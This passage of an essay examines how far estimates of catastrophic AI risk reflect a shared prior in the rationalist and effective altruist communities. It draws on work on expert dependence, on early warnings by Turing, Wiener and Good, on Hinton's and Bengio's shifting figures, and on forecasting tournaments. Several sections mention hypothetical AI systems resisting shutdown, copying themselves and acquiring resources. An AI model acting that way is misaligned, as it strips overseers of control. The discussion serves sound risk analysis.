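If two more friends independently give warnings as informative as the first, her odds rise to 27 to 9, or 75%. If they are only repeating what the first friend said, her odds stay at 3 to 9, or 25%. If the two friends have each looked into it a little, and their warnings each multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, her estimate should be about 43%. Ines hears the same three warnings in each case, so she needs to know how her friends came to believe in the danger to tell which estimate is right.

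In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) used this kind of reasoning to explain when the number of experts on one side should impress a non-expert. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who all got it from the same source is no better evidence than hearing it from one of them.

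Even a follower who sometimes disagrees with a guru may add no evidence when she agrees. Her agreement is further evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. If she agrees 80% of the time in both cases, or 40% in both, her agreement is not further evidence. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If she agrees 90% of the time when the guru is right and 45% when the guru is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that the guru is right.

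Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can have this power. The second person might reach the conclusion by a completely separate route, like another eyewitness. Or she might start from the first person's reasons, look for objections he missed, and agree only after answering them. Rohin Shah's estimate is somewhere between the two. He chose his own probabilities, but any mistake in Carlsmith's six premises could have affected both his estimate and Carlsmith's.

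Goldman thought scientists usually deserve some presumption of independence because they criticise one another's work. But he warned against simply siding with the majority when experts are divided, since the larger side could contain more reflectors.

### Can a follower's opinion still count?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption, and he doesn't find the examples of the guru and the rumour convincing either. One reason to doubt the principle is that people choose whom to follow. If followers would have abandoned an incompetent guru, their staying is evidence of the guru's competence.

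Jennifer Lackey distinguishes between autonomous and non-autonomous dependence in her chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2013), as Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence*. An autonomously dependent person considers whether her source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence and compares the new belief with what she already knows. Lackey argues that such a person's opinion can add weight even though she got it from someone else.

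Barnett illustrates this with an exam. You can't answer a logic question, so you look at your neighbours' papers. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other. All three are equally good at logic, but you saw Chad copy Beth. If he copied blindly, each answer has only one independent judgment behind it.

Now suppose that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad copies her answer and then checks it. He corrects half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. Leaving Anna aside, Beth's answer is 83% likely to be right before Chad checks it, and 91% likely if he checks it and still agrees. If Chad were as reliable as Beth and had reached the same answer independently, it would be 96%. So Chad's agreement after checking is substantial evidence, though weaker than a second independent answer.

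Lackey agrees that a blind copier adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality, since he would have copied anyone. Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn tells a chicken's sex from how it moves its head, while millions of other people tell it from how the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, we should think the two are equally likely. The millions count as one judge because we knew in advance that they would all give the same answer.

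Barnett therefore defines dependence by what we could have predicted. If Beth's answer would let us predict Chad's with certainty, his answer adds nothing to hers. If Chad first decides whether Beth is reliable, and we don't know what he decided, we learn from his copying that he trusts her. This adds weight, but only because we have learned something about Beth.

Among the forum users who deferred to Ajeya Cotra on timelines, those who had studied her methods and would have rejected a bad forecast gave outsiders some extra reason to trust her. Users who deferred to her because others did added little or nothing, as in a cascade. The deference survey didn't distinguish between the two groups.

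Another of Barnett's cases weakens the argument that people who disagree must be thinking for themselves. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He sometimes disagrees with her and is right more often than not, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Likewise, an attendee at the Summit who borrowed a colleague's 20% and raised it to 35% because she felt gloomy would have made the answers more varied without adding any evidence.

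### Shared evidence and shared error

People who accept the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe may agree because the argument is sound, not because they are biased. Mathematicians who read the same sound proof all accept it for that reason.

Evidence that several people share should count only once. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with this problem, in which a decision maker consults experts who have seen some of the same information. Suppose that three advisers have read the same report, which triples the odds of a danger, and each has also made a private observation that doubles them. Starting from 10%, the correct answer is 73%, because the report counts once and each observation counts separately. Treating the advisers as fully independent would count the report three times and give 96%. If the decision maker instead dismissed two of them as repeating the first, two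 observations would be lost and the answer would be 40%.

A safety researcher at an AI lab such as Anthropic may have learned the argument for catastrophe from the same essays as everyone on LessWrong, but she may also have seen unpublished tests of how AI systems behave. If those tests affected her opinion, it adds something to theirs. It would be a mistake to ignore her opinion because she read the same essays, but the arguments in those essays shouldn't be counted twice.

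Shared evidence can mislead everyone who relies on it. If published tests made AI systems look more dangerous than they are, even fair readers would all overestimate the risk, and their errors would be correlated just as if they shared a prejudice. A small effective number therefore doesn't show that the judges are biased. A group with an effective number of one could also still be right, like the four engineers who repeated their professor's well-founded figure for the bridge.

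People who read the same argument can still add something by checking it for mistakes. Suppose a proof is wrong, and each mathematician who reads it has a 50% chance of noticing. Five who read it separately will all miss the mistake only about 3% of the time. But if one wrong proof in five contains a mistake that none of them can notice because they share the same training, the five will miss about 22% of mistakes, and adding more readers with that training could not bring this below 20%. *Value of independence between experts* similarly argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis.

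A shared blind spot is more likely to survive in the argument for catastrophe than in a proof, because some of the argument's steps are harder to check. Readers can check fairly directly whether a system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. They have much less to go on in judging how likely engineers are to build such a system and fail to contain it, so their answers depend more on assumptions they already had. Agreement among people with the same background can therefore come from sound reasoning on the first question and from shared assumptions on the second.

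### "You only believe that because of your community"

Critics often put the point more bluntly, telling a worried researcher that she believes in the danger only because of the people around her. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* considers the example of someone raised as a Mormon, who could easily have grown up in a society with a different religion. Against the researcher, the full argument would be:

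1. She gives a high estimate because she belongs to the community.
2. The community would have led her to a high estimate even if the risk were low.
3. If the source of a belief would have produced it even if it were false, and the believer has no independent support for it, she should be less confident.
4. She has no independent support for her estimate, so she should be less confident in it.

The first premise is hard to establish for any one person. She may have joined the community because she was already worried about AI, in which case her membership explains how she got her job better than it explains why she is worried.

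Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Someone who learned first aid only because the pottery class was full still has good reason to believe what the instructor taught her. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The second premise makes the argument more than a fallacy. It applies Goldman's test to a whole community, and the test is whether its members would be worried even if there were nothing to worry about.

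If people have spent far more effort looking for reasons to worry than for reasons not to, as Sempere argued, the community could produce high estimates even if the risk were low. But it also publishes its reasoning and has paid for criticism, which gives its members some chance of discovering that they are wrong. The second premise is probably true of some members and false of others. Someone who adopted a friend's number would have done so whatever the risk was, while someone who spent a year trying to refute the argument might have succeeded if it were bad.

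Most of the difficulty in the rest of the argument comes from the phrase "independent support." The researcher can answer the critic by explaining why a capable system might resist shutdown. The critic can reply that the community also taught the researcher to find that explanation convincing. But nearly everyone learned from other people how to judge arguments, so this reply would cast doubt on almost any belief, including the critic's.

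Roger White examined such arguments in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010) and doubted that learning the cause of a belief is enough to undermine it. The cause can matter because it is evidence that we are unreliable on the subject, or because it draws our attention to equally capable people who disagree. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that studying at Oxford rather than Harvard was part of the reason he accepted the distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. Able philosophers at Harvard knew the arguments and rejected the distinction, and their disagreement would have been just as good a reason for doubt if Cohen had never thought about where he went to university.

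On this view, the critic of the worried researcher should look for evidence that people like her make mistakes on this subject, or for equally informed people who disagree, instead of asking where she got her belief. Either finding would give her a good reason to reconsider.

A successful debunking argument also shows less than critics sometimes suppose. It removes a reason to think the risk is high, but it doesn't give a reason to think the risk is low. If Ines found out that all three of her friends would have warned her whatever the truth was, she should go back to 10%, not drop to zero.

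### Sceptics have a background too

*The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* notes that the philosopher Amia Srinivasan has argued that debunking arguments always defeat themselves. Even if that claim is too strong, anyone who makes a debunking argument should be ready to answer it. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) argues that we can reasonably dismiss our opponents as biased less often than we might like, and that we need principled ways to look for bias in ourselves as well as in others.

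Many sceptics about AI catastrophe trained in machine learning, a field that rewards measured results on existing systems. The researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot study disliked arguments that seemed too philosophical or had too little data behind them. This attitude has served their field well, but if the danger comes from systems unlike any that exist today, the same attitude could lead a generation of researchers to underestimate the risk together. Many of the sceptics also earn their living from AI, and people don't like to think that their work might be dangerous. A critic could run the same debunking argument against the sceptics, with "machine-learning department" in place of "community", though it would also need evidence for its second premise.

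Surveying more people doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose the 655 published researchers whom AI Impacts asked about the next 100 years shared an error of about 10 points, and the 59 Summit attendees shared one of the same size, perhaps in the opposite direction. Given how much the answers varied within each group, the Summit attendees' average would typically be wrong by about 10.5 points and the researchers' average by about 10, so having 11 times as many respondents would make almost no difference.

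Applying the discount to only one side can move the estimate far in either direction. Suppose Ines again starts at 10%. Three people from one community warn her, and three people from one university department reassure her. If their opinions were independent, each warning would triple her odds and each reassurance would divide them by three. She stays at 10% if she counts all six in full or treats each trio as a single opinion. But if she treats only the warnings as a single opinion, she falls to about 1%, and if she treats only the reassurances that way, she rises to 50%.

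The fair discount may differ between the two groups. Published AI researchers work on many different problems in many countries, whereas a single organisation chose whom to invite to the Summit, partly for their interest in existential risk. That is a reason to expect the researchers to share less error. But many of them had barely thought about the question, and people who guess at an unfamiliar risk may all assume that the future will be much like the past.

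## Do people outside the communities reach similar estimates?

We can test whether worry about AI comes only from the rationalist and effective altruist communities by looking at people they never reached. When someone in another period, country or profession arrives at the same concern without the communities' help, shared priors can't be its whole cause.

Agreement from people outside the communities is better evidence for the concern about AI than for a particular risk estimate, because outsiders may have reached the concern themselves but borrowed the number. For example, Vera smells gas in her kitchen, and a neighbour who has also smelled it tells her there is a one in ten chance of an explosion. If Vera repeats that figure to the fire brigade, she gives them independent evidence of a leak, but the estimate is still only her neighbour's.

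### Warnings that predate the communities

The mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the earliest warnings in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He supposed for the sake of argument that people would build thinking machines, and expected the machines to overtake us fairly soon afterwards, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, but did not say they would kill anyone. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he called the danger remote, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

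Norbert Wiener gave a fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He worried mainly about speed. IBM had a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People might not work out how such a machine reached its decisions until long after it had acted on them, which could be too late to switch it off. The machine might also follow its instructions too literally. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles it can't sell, and a military machine that wins on points at the cost of national survival.

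Wiener had already made two parts of the modern argument, that people may give a machine the wrong goal and that they may be unable to correct it. He thought people would be too slow to correct it, but did not claim that a machine would resist being switched off.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example, published a refutation in *Science* a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. So an informed sceptic was disputing the danger in 1960 too.

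The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first by 2000. *I. J. Good*, by Boys Who Cried AI, lists this as a failed forecast. His estimate was of the probability that the machine would arrive, not that it would cause disaster. Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by stating that human survival depended on building one early.

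Good later changed his mind. In autobiographical notes from 1998, two years before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. James Barrat quotes the notes in *Our Final Invention*.

Turing, Wiener and Good did not give a p(doom), but they show that people could become concerned about AI without the communities' influence. They did not arrive at their concerns independently of one another, however. Turing and Wiener both mentioned Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagined machines evolving to dominate people, and Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. The communities later adopted their ideas, especially the intelligence explosion, so a rationalist who repeats Good's argument today adds no independent support for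 it.

### Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Its first edition, published in 1995 when Yudkowsky was a teenager, included the question of what would happen if the field succeeded.

Russell dates his main idea to a winter evening in 2014 when, according to *AI and Uncertainty*, he was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It occurred to him that AI should support moments like this one, whose value nobody could write down as an objective. According to the journalist Harry de Quetteville, Russell came to believe the whole field had made a profoundly dangerous mistake.

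Russell thinks it was a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed objective. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from people's behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let us switch it off, because our wish to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. He proposes this as a solution to Wiener's problem, and quotes Wiener in *Human Compatible* (2019).

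Russell had also come across the communities' arguments before that evening. The 2009 third edition of his textbook discusses Yudkowsky's work on making AI friendly. In 2015 he went to the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, and the next year Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to launch his research centre. The money came too late to explain his concern. The arguments may have contributed, although he had older sources for much the same ideas. He doesn't give a probability in his account of how he became concerned.

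### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI (CBS News, *“Godfather of artificial intelligence” leaves Google*, 2023). He had come to think digital systems have a great advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then share everything they learned, while people have to explain things to one another in words.

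His reason for expecting danger is close to instrumental convergence. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI systems may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people, even if nobody intends any harm.

Hinton had known the communities' version of the argument for years. According to *The New Yorker*, he talked with Nick Bostrom at a meeting in 2015. Hinton was already pessimistic, remarking that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he did not expect such systems before 2070. By his own account, the main change in his view in 2023 was that he expected them sooner. The communities therefore probably did not convert him suddenly, but it is unclear from this how much Bostrom influenced him.

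His estimates since then look steadier than they are:

| Date | Outcome | What Hinton said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | An existential catastrophe | Above 50% in his own view, 10–20% after allowing for other people's |
| December 2024 | Human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | AI kills everyone within 10 years | 10% seems reasonable, 1% would be foolish |
| October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades | 10–20%, as a sign of serious risk and not a specific prediction |

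The first row gives both Hinton's own impression of the risk and his estimate after considering other people's opinions, which the communities call an "independent impression" and an "all-things-considered belief". Hinton said that the lower range, his well-known 10–20%, took into account the opinions of everybody he knew, so counting it alongside their estimates would count some of their views twice. His own impression was much higher, so if deferring to others affected his public estimate, it probably lowered it.

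Hinton gave the September figure when a BBC presenter asked him about an Anthropic researcher's claim that the chance was above 10% within ten years. He found the claim reasonable but said that nobody really knew how to estimate it. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, adds that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. A 10% chance over 30 years averages about 0.35% a year, and a 10% chance over 10 years averages about 1% a year, so Hinton's estimate of the annual risk could roughly triple even if he kept repeating "10%".

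In October he defended the number by telling the *Guardian* that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The comparison is a good reason to act on a 10% risk, but it is not evidence that the estimate is correct.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, has written the most detailed account of changing his mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he read *Human Compatible* before it was published and understood its argument "intellectually", but carried on with his research because he still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

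When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He decided that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away. He put 90% confidence on that range in this post and 95% in another from the same year, so the percentages are probably not very precise. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent reliably controllable.

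The timing is good evidence that he did not simply defer to the communities. He had spoken at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017 and read Russell in 2019, and neither made him change course. He also had a strong motive not to be convinced, since he had spent his career on this technology. Time reports that he compared the realisation to learning he had been building a bomb.

Even so, other people helped Bengio interpret what he saw. He got the argument about misaligned goals from Russell, and he credits Hinton with explaining why human-level systems would quickly become superhuman. In spring 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the post he also cites Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Bostrom's institute, and thanks David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who both work on AI safety.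 The judgments of Russell, Hinton and Bengio are therefore not fully independent, though they are surely partly so.

We also hear about Hinton and Bengio because they changed their minds. Among thousands of senior researchers, some would probably have become alarmed in 2023 regardless of the true risk, and the press had little reason to interview those who did not. Surveys of published researchers avoid that problem, and the median estimate in them was only 5%.

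### What the public thinks

Many members of the public are worried too. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans said they were very or somewhat worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In early 2023 the figure was 55%. In a YouGov poll that April, 46% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth.

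Neither poll asked for a probability. Someone who thinks extinction is 0.1% likely may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely may say she isn't very concerned because she can do nothing about it and has to worry about paying rent.

Americans seem much less worried about AI when a survey compares it with other dangers. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked Americans in 2023 which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. About 4% chose AI, and 42% chose nuclear war. These results are consistent with YouGov's, because people can worry about several things at once. But whether the public appears to share the communities' fears can depend on whether a writer cites the 46% or the 4%.

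Asking the public for probabilities might not help, because most people probably haven't worked out a number before being asked. That would explain why the question's wording mattered so much in the experiment with college graduates that Grace and colleagues mention.

In a 2024 Australian survey, about 80% of respondents agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The wording is close to that of a one-sentence statement released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with effective altruist funding. Obsolete notes that Hinton and Bengio were the statement's lead signatories, followed by the heads of the top AI labs. Some respondents may have agreed because they remembered headlines about the statement.

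Even the 2015 poll can't rule out this route. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned about AI in the press the year before, and Musk had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. Films are another likely source of the public's worry, and *The Terminator* (1984) predates the rationalist community. Worry that came from films would be more independent of the communities, but it wouldn't be better evidence.

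### China and other countries

Worry about AI doesn't closely match where the communities are. In 2019 the World Risk Poll asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. In Latin America and the Caribbean, where the communities are fairly small, 49% expected mostly harm, slightly more than the 47% in North America. In China the figure was 9%. But respondents could easily have taken "harm" to mean losing a job, and the poll was done before most people had used a chatbot.

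AI Impacts got higher estimates from researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia. This is some of the best evidence against the thesis that practitioners' estimates reflect a prior shared within the rationalist and effective altruist communities. No published survey seems to have specifically examined how researchers in China arrived at their estimates or whether they had read the communities' work.

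Some leading Chinese scientists have publicly said that the danger from AI is serious. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Bengio, Russell and others in a statement warning of catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes. FAR AI, a safety nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, helped convene the meeting. Yao is eminent enough to say what he thinks, but people close to the communities helped arrange the occasion and probably wrote some of the statement.

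The Chinese press also reports the communities' estimates. Hubinger posted his 10% estimate on X, the BBC asked Hinton about it, and Business Insider reported Hinton's answer. Two days after the interview, 凤凰网 reported the figure in Chinese but credited it to Jacob Coxon instead of Hubinger, apparently by mistake. If a reader in Chengdu then told a pollster that the risk was about 10%, her estimate would look independent of the communities.

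Chinese readers also see criticism of Hinton's figure. 澎湃新闻's *“我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the figure is one famous scientist's intuition and distorts public understanding.

### Informed people who disagree

Huang made these remarks on a *New York Times* podcast in September 2026. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that the 10% is not grounded in science or research, and that coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific. He is right that the number isn't derived from data, and Hinton agrees. Huang also thinks such predictions do harm, for example by scaring young people away from college, and that the people who make them have a horrible record. But his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies need, and the weak basis for an estimate doesn't show that the risk is low. Constantin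 notes that Huang said in the same interview that labs without control of their AI should not release it.

LeCun is a better test, because he shared a prize and much of a research career with Hinton and Bengio and had seen the same systems. He argues that the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, so an intelligent machine needn't have it. He also expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. Supporters of instrumental convergence reply that their argument never assumed such a desire. They also doubt that gradual improvement is possible if the first serious failure is fatal. LeCun also used to argue that existing systems were far from human abilities, but recent progress has weakened that argument.

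Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argues instead that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity should also be clever enough to understand what we meant by our instructions. Bengio replies in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that understanding what people want is not the same as doing it. Corporations regularly find loopholes in laws, often while knowing what the legislators intended. His reply shows that misbehaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in systems whose developers trained them to follow intentions.

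Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, in Toronto in June 2023. About two-thirds of the audience agreed beforehand that AI research posed an existential threat, and slightly fewer agreed afterwards. At Harvard, where Soares presented only the case for worry, estimates rose. People choose to attend such events, and a vote for or against is less precise than a probability. Still, the contrast suggests that hearing only one side explains some of the rise at Harvard.

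Other critics think researchers are worrying about the wrong things. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote asking whether we are having "the wrong nightmares" about AI. Another observer complained that Bengio had warned about future deception by AI without mentioning the fake videos that already affect public debate. These criticisms are mostly about which problems deserve attention, so a person could accept them all and still think extinction was 10% likely.

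### Agreeing that the risk is real without agreeing on its size

Bengio's FAQ shows how far apart two people can end up after agreeing on almost everything. He asks experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society and regulation don't change much:

- *A*: within ten years, we will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
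- *C*: given *A*, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: even if *A* happens, followed by *B* or *C*, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then approximately:

*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*)) × (1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*))

If *B* and *C* are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens. Bengio gives no values in the FAQ, but in July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he estimated the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. He gave *A* 50%, thought it more likely than not that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity, and put the chance of holding off such an attack at perhaps 50%. A middle term of 80% gives his total, since 50% × 80% × 50% is 20%.

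Suppose a colleague accepts all of this except the last step, and thinks existing defences would work 90% of the time. Her estimate is 4%, one fifth of the first. Yet both people believe that superhuman AI may arrive within ten years and that someone will probably misuse it or lose control of it. Both could have signed the May 2023 statement, or the October 2026 letter in which Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

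Bengio's total is also somewhat broader than a p(doom) in Hinton's sense. His definition of catastrophe includes severe damage to democracy and human rights, and *B* covers malicious people as well as AI systems that don't follow instructions. An outsider who estimates 20% may therefore be less worried about extinction than an insider who estimates 10%.

Evidence from outside the communities supports concern much better than it supports any particular number. Turing, Wiener and Good were worried before the communities existed, and Bengio became worried only after seeing what recent systems could do. None of them independently arrived at a figure like the 25% median from the Summit on Existential Security. Hinton's own impression of the risk was even higher, but he formed it after years of contact with the argument, and he reported a lower figure because of the opinions of people around him.

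## What happens when worried and sceptical forecasters are tested against each other?

Most outsiders with an opinion about AI catastrophe have no forecasting record. Superforecasters do, and few of them have ties to effective altruism. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked them to argue with people who are more worried about AI, first in a large tournament and then in a smaller, longer study. It has also begun checking the forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

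### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 AI specialists and the 15 existential-risk specialists whose median forecast for extinction from AI was 4.75%. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview about the tournament with Karger, the institute's research director. He and Philip Tetlock had the idea for the tournament soon after Toby Ord published *The Precipice*. People kept citing Ord's risk estimates, and Karger and Tetlock wanted to know whether anyone else would give similar ones.

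Their team spent about six months on definitions. The definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long, so participants who disagreed were still forecasting the same event.

Participants first made forecasts in private. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, and everyone could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

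These were the median estimates for 2100:

| Outcome | Experts on that risk | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (first forecast) | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes human extinction (final forecast) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Something outside human control, such as an asteroid, causes extinction | 0.004% | Almost the same |

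The gap on extinction from AI shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to read much into the change, since news about AI safety during those months might have reassured the experts. Dropouts could also have narrowed the gap. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

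Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two got no further. That expert was clearly deferring to Ord, though we don't know how many others were. In other threads, forecasters revised their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

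Participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format. One had worked with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Another had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and kept wanting to set up a call.

### Did effective altruism make the experts more worried?

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This fits the shared-prior thesis, because the group with more ties to effective altruism gave higher estimates. But the experts also knew more about the risks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of those ties from that of knowledge. Comparing AI experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't would be more useful, although attendance is a crude measure of influence.

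The nuclear forecasts give some reason to doubt that the communities' ideas about AI explain the whole gap. Nuclear experts thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as superforecasters did, nearly the same ratio as for AI. They can't have got their figure from Ord, who put the chance of any existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years at 0.1%. People who study a danger for a living may worry about it more than generalists do, either because they understand it better or because worried people choose such work.

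The experts agreed with superforecasters about the risks from asteroids and other natural causes, for which there are millions of years of evidence. The two groups disagreed about risks with little past data, where their starting assumptions therefore had more influence.

Self-selection in both groups may also have narrowed the gap. Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions wouldn't be enjoyable.

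The 0.38% figure also may not be a precise belief. When the institute asked members of the public the same questions, their median estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million after they saw the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning. The institute then tried a list without the rarest events, and several people chose the lowest number on it, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities, but when Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried the experiment on them or on the experts.

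### A longer argument between 22 people

A reasonable objection to the tournament is that people argued too little and too badly to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute addressed this in its next study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), for which it recruited 22 generalist forecasters and specialists because they disagreed about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, 250 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.1%.

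The researchers had four possible explanations for a gap like this. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might expect different things in the next few years. They might agree about those years but expect different things later. Or they might have different views of the world in general, such as whether governments usually respond well to new dangers.

Each person spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the study. By the end, Karger thought, they largely understood one another's arguments, yet their views had barely moved closer together. He saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have made them agree. This counts against the idea that either sceptics or worried people hold their views only because they haven't heard the other side's case properly.

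To test the second explanation, the researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted questions that would be settled by 2030, so they could see who was right. One of the most important for the worried group was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would conclude that the best systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Another was whether two major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year. Karger suggested that such a war might matter because governments would invest heavily in AI to win it.

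The sceptics said the evaluator's finding would raise their estimate too, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. Even with that finding, they would still be 24 points below the worried group's original figure. On average, the answer to the best single question the researchers found would close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

The two groups agreed much more about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. If we assume that only such systems could cause the catastrophe, the worried group's forecasts imply about a 28% chance that they would do so once built, and the sceptics' forecasts about 0.11%. So nearly all of the disagreement was about what would happen after people built these systems.

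The two groups also gave surprisingly similar forecasts for the next 1,000 years. The worried group put the chance at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%, that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Rodriguez concluded that the sceptics weren't confident that AI would go well and mainly thought it would take longer to go badly.

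That is probably true of some of them, but the two answers are hard to reconcile. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over 1,000 years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, which is 27 times the sceptics' estimate. The 1,000-year question covered more outcomes, and the sceptics may have expected most of the danger to come after 2100. People asked about the next millennium may also give estimates with very little basis.

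### Who has been right about AI progress?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
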